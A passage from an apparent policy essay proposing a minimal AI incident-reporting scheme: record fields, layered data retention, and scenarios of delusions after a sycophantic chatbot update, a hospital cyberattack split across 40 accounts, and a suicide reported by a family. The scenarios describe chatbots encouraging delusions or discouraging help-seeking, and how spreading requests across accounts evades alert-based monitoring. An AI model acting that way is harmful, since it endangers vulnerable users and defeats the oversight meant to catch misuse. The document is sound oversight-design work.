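| Severity | Which cases are the most urgent? |
| Week or month | Did the rise come before or after the change? |
| Product and broad user group | Is the harm worse in one app, or among teenagers? |
| Account code | Are these 20 people, or one person 20 times? |
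| Action taken | Did anybody step in? |
| Outcome | Was anybody hurt? |
| Source of the record | Do two entries describe the same event? |
| Total use | Did the harm become more common, or the product more popular? |

The version field has to identify more than the underlying model. Under the EU code, a model with different tools or safeguards counts as a different version. A change to a chatbot's standing instructions should count too. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night in April 2025. If that change had its own version number, a record could give only the week of a conversation and still show whether it took place before or after the change.

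The record needs to include the alert threshold, because without it a regulator could mistake a change of settings for a reduction in harm. If the company in the first section's example switched from the low threshold to the high one, alerts would fall from about 10,000 per million conversations to 550, even though nobody would be safer.

Fields that are vague on their own can identify someone when combined. The hypothetical chatbot's 300 delusion cases a month are about 70 a week. If the record divided users into five world regions and two age groups, each combination would have about seven cases a week. If it used 100 countries and five age groups, most combinations would have none, and nearly every case would be the only one in its combination. The user group should therefore be no more detailed than "adult, Europe".

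A minimal record needs separate fields for severity and outcome, because severity is a judgment made when the alert is raised, and the outcome may not be known for months. A record of the last night described in the *Raine v. OpenAI* complaint would look harmless if it included only the severity, but adding the outcome would let an investigator see that the classifier had failed.

The source matters because several people may report the same event. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff sent 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. CSET recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports because each has gaps. A regulator that did this would need each report's source to avoid counting the same death more than once.

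A minimal record doesn't need names, exact times or the text of the conversation, because a company or regulator can notice a harm and start investigating without them. The same is true of some fields in the published templates, such as the OECD's list of the AI principles that an incident affected. Other template fields, such as whether the training data was to blame, are useful later but aren't needed to start an investigation.

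The only free text in the record is the reporter's own sentence or two about a harm filed under "other".

### Three layers

No organisation needs all 11 fields in one file. Total use belongs with counts across many people, separate from the outcomes of individual cases. Separating the fields also limits how much a thief, a buyer or a court could get at once. The arrangement below is an untested proposal, and its time limits are judgments.

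| Layer | What it holds | Who holds it | When it is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts | Users flagged and total use, by week, version, category and broad group | The provider, with a copy for the regulator | Never, because it describes no individual |
| Weekly scores behind the counts | Scores for each account code | The provider | After 12 weeks |
| 2. Case records | Every field except total use, with no text from the chat | The provider and the regulator | After one year, or five if somebody confirms a serious harm |
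| 3. Content | The conversations needed for one case | Whoever already has them | When the case closes or the preservation order ends |

The weekly scores are the most sensitive part of the first two layers, but the provider needs them to count people instead of alerts. It changes each account's code every 12 weeks and combines small groups before publishing any counts.

Three things create a case record: a report from a person, a single alert of the highest severity, or classifier flags on the same account in at least four of 12 weeks. In the earlier example, where 300 users develop delusions, the repeated-flag rule would create about 324 records, 46 of them about people without delusions. The provider links each record to an account in a separate table that the regulator doesn't receive, and deletes the link along with the record.

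A year is long enough for most late reports, if they take about as long as the 170-day average for self-driving incidents. Confirmed cases stay on record for five years, the minimum in the EU code. If a relative or doctor reports directly to the regulator, it keeps their contact details until its investigation ends.

The third layer requires no new archive. Consumer chats, business logs and customers' own storage follow their existing rules until there is a reason to intervene. At that point, either the user can agree to share the text, or a regulator or court can order the holder to stop deleting one account's conversations for 90 days. The regulator or court can extend the order once if it gives reasons. The order doesn't allow anyone to read the conversations, which would require the user's consent or a separate court decision.

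Such an order would be far narrower than the one in the *New York Times* case, which covered nearly everyone's deleted chats. But it would work only if whoever issues it knows which account to name.

### A gradual rise in delusions after an update

Suppose the over-agreeable chatbot handles 5 million conversations a week. Before the update, the classifier raises 550 alerts about delusions per million conversations. Afterwards, the rate rises by 10 per million each week, because delusions take time to develop. The table shows the expected z-scores, which measure how large a rise is relative to chance variation, for two ways of checking the count.

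| Week after the update | Alerts | z, compared with the week before | z, compared with the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2,850 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2,900 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2,950 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Staff who compare each week with the one before would probably never notice the rise. If they compare each week with the old version's normal rate and investigate at a z of 3, they would notice it in the fourth week. The regulator would also see the rise in its first monthly return, which would show 11,500 alerts instead of the expected 11,000 (a z of 4.8).

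This may be optimistic. If each affected user sets off five alerts, the total varies more by chance, and the company wouldn't reach a z of 3 until the eighth week. The regulator would have to wait for the second return.

Staff would then check that the classifier hadn't changed, run the same test prompts on both versions and, if the new one was more encouraging, withdraw it. They could do this without reading a customer's chat. Reports would arrive more slowly. At the typical reporting rate for drugs, they would eventually increase from about six a month to 18, but they would add outcomes the company can't see, such as hospital stays.

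Staff still couldn't tell whether the update had caused new delusions. People who already had strange beliefs might simply talk more to a chatbot that agreed with them, which would also increase alerts. The account codes would help a little, because staff could check whether the classifier had flagged the same accounts under the old version. But the old version might have ended those conversations by disagreeing, so a lack of earlier flags wouldn't prove that a delusion was new.

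The design would fail if the classifier had no category for delusions. The company would have to wait for someone to describe the problem under "other", and would then have no earlier rate to compare the new one with.

It would also fail for a companion app with 50,000 users. At the same rates, its count of delusions would rise from one to three every two months, which is too few for any test to detect the change. The developer of the underlying model could add up the counts from many such apps, but only if they all recorded the model version and used the same categories.

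### A cyberattack spread over many accounts

The design works well against a careless attacker who uses a single account, because the provider can see all the alerts under one code.

Suppose attackers plan a break-in at a group of hospitals. They use 40 accounts belonging to three software companies that build on the same model. Each account sends five requests over a month, and each request could have come from an ordinary technician. That adds 200 conversations to the 20 million in the first layer. No single request is alarming enough to create a record in the second layer, so nobody at the AI company notices.

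The hospitals will probably find out first, when their security staff discover the intruder or their systems stop working. That could take weeks. The hospitals can report the type of attack, the date and the damage, but they may have to mark the product as unknown. Hugging Face announced its break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and OpenAI had records of its own tests to check.

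The regulator could send details of the attack to every large provider. Under the EU code, companies also agree to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. But a provider that kept no conversation text could search only its alerts, and this attack triggered none. The regulator couldn't order anyone to preserve the conversations, because nobody knows which accounts to name. If the hospitals took more than 30 days to notice the attack, the provider's ordinary logs of the first requests would be gone.

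This attack therefore justifies an exception to the third layer. For the models most capable of hacking, automated systems could scan recent text in the customer's storage, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs, and create a case record if they find a pattern. If all 40 accounts belonged to one software company, the scan might reveal the attack before it was over. If the accounts were spread across three companies, the scan would work only if all three let the system compare their conversations.

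Agreeing on definitions early would speed up the response, because nobody would have to argue about them during an attack. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) begins with a preparatory phase, in which providers define which events count as incidents, followed by a separate phase for rapid response. Even with good preparation, investigators might never learn who owned the accounts or whether the attackers could have carried out the attack without the model.

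### A death that a family reports

Suppose a 40-year-old man dies by suicide after months of conversations with a companion app built on another company's model. Ten weeks later his sister unlocks his phone, reads the chats and reports his death to the regulator. No statistic would have revealed the death, because one death barely changes a rate among millions of users.

Someone reporting harm to an app's user can supply the product, the month, the outcome and their relationship to the user. The regulator orders the app's owner and the model company to stop deleting the user's data the day the report arrives. How much of that data the model company still has depends on how quickly the person reported the harm.

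| Time between the death and the report | Conversations, if kept for 30 days | Weekly scores | Case record, if an alert created one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | The last 9 days before he died | The last 9 weeks | Yes |
| 10 weeks | None | The last 2 weeks | Yes |
| 6 months | None | None | Yes |
| 18 months | None | None | No |

The app's owner and the phone may each have the whole conversation, but the regulator could learn something important from the case record before anyone reads either copy. If the record shows that the classifier flagged his account in six of 12 weeks and that the action taken was "none", the regulator knows that the software detected a risk and nobody responded. If there is no record, either the classifier missed him or it was never running, and the regulator can ask which.

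Whoever legally represents him must agree before anyone reads the chats. He might not have wanted his family to see them, so an independent reviewer could read them and report only what the chatbot had said about suicide. The transcript would show whether the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help, but not whether it caused his death. The transcript would also be incomplete if he had deleted some chats.

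If he had run an open-weight model on his own computer, there would be no counts, scores or case record. The sister's report and the computer would be the only evidence.

The design also depends on somebody connecting the alerts to the outcome. If she had never unlocked the phone, the case record might have contained a series of alerts and an outcome marked "unknown". The company would have deleted the record after a year.
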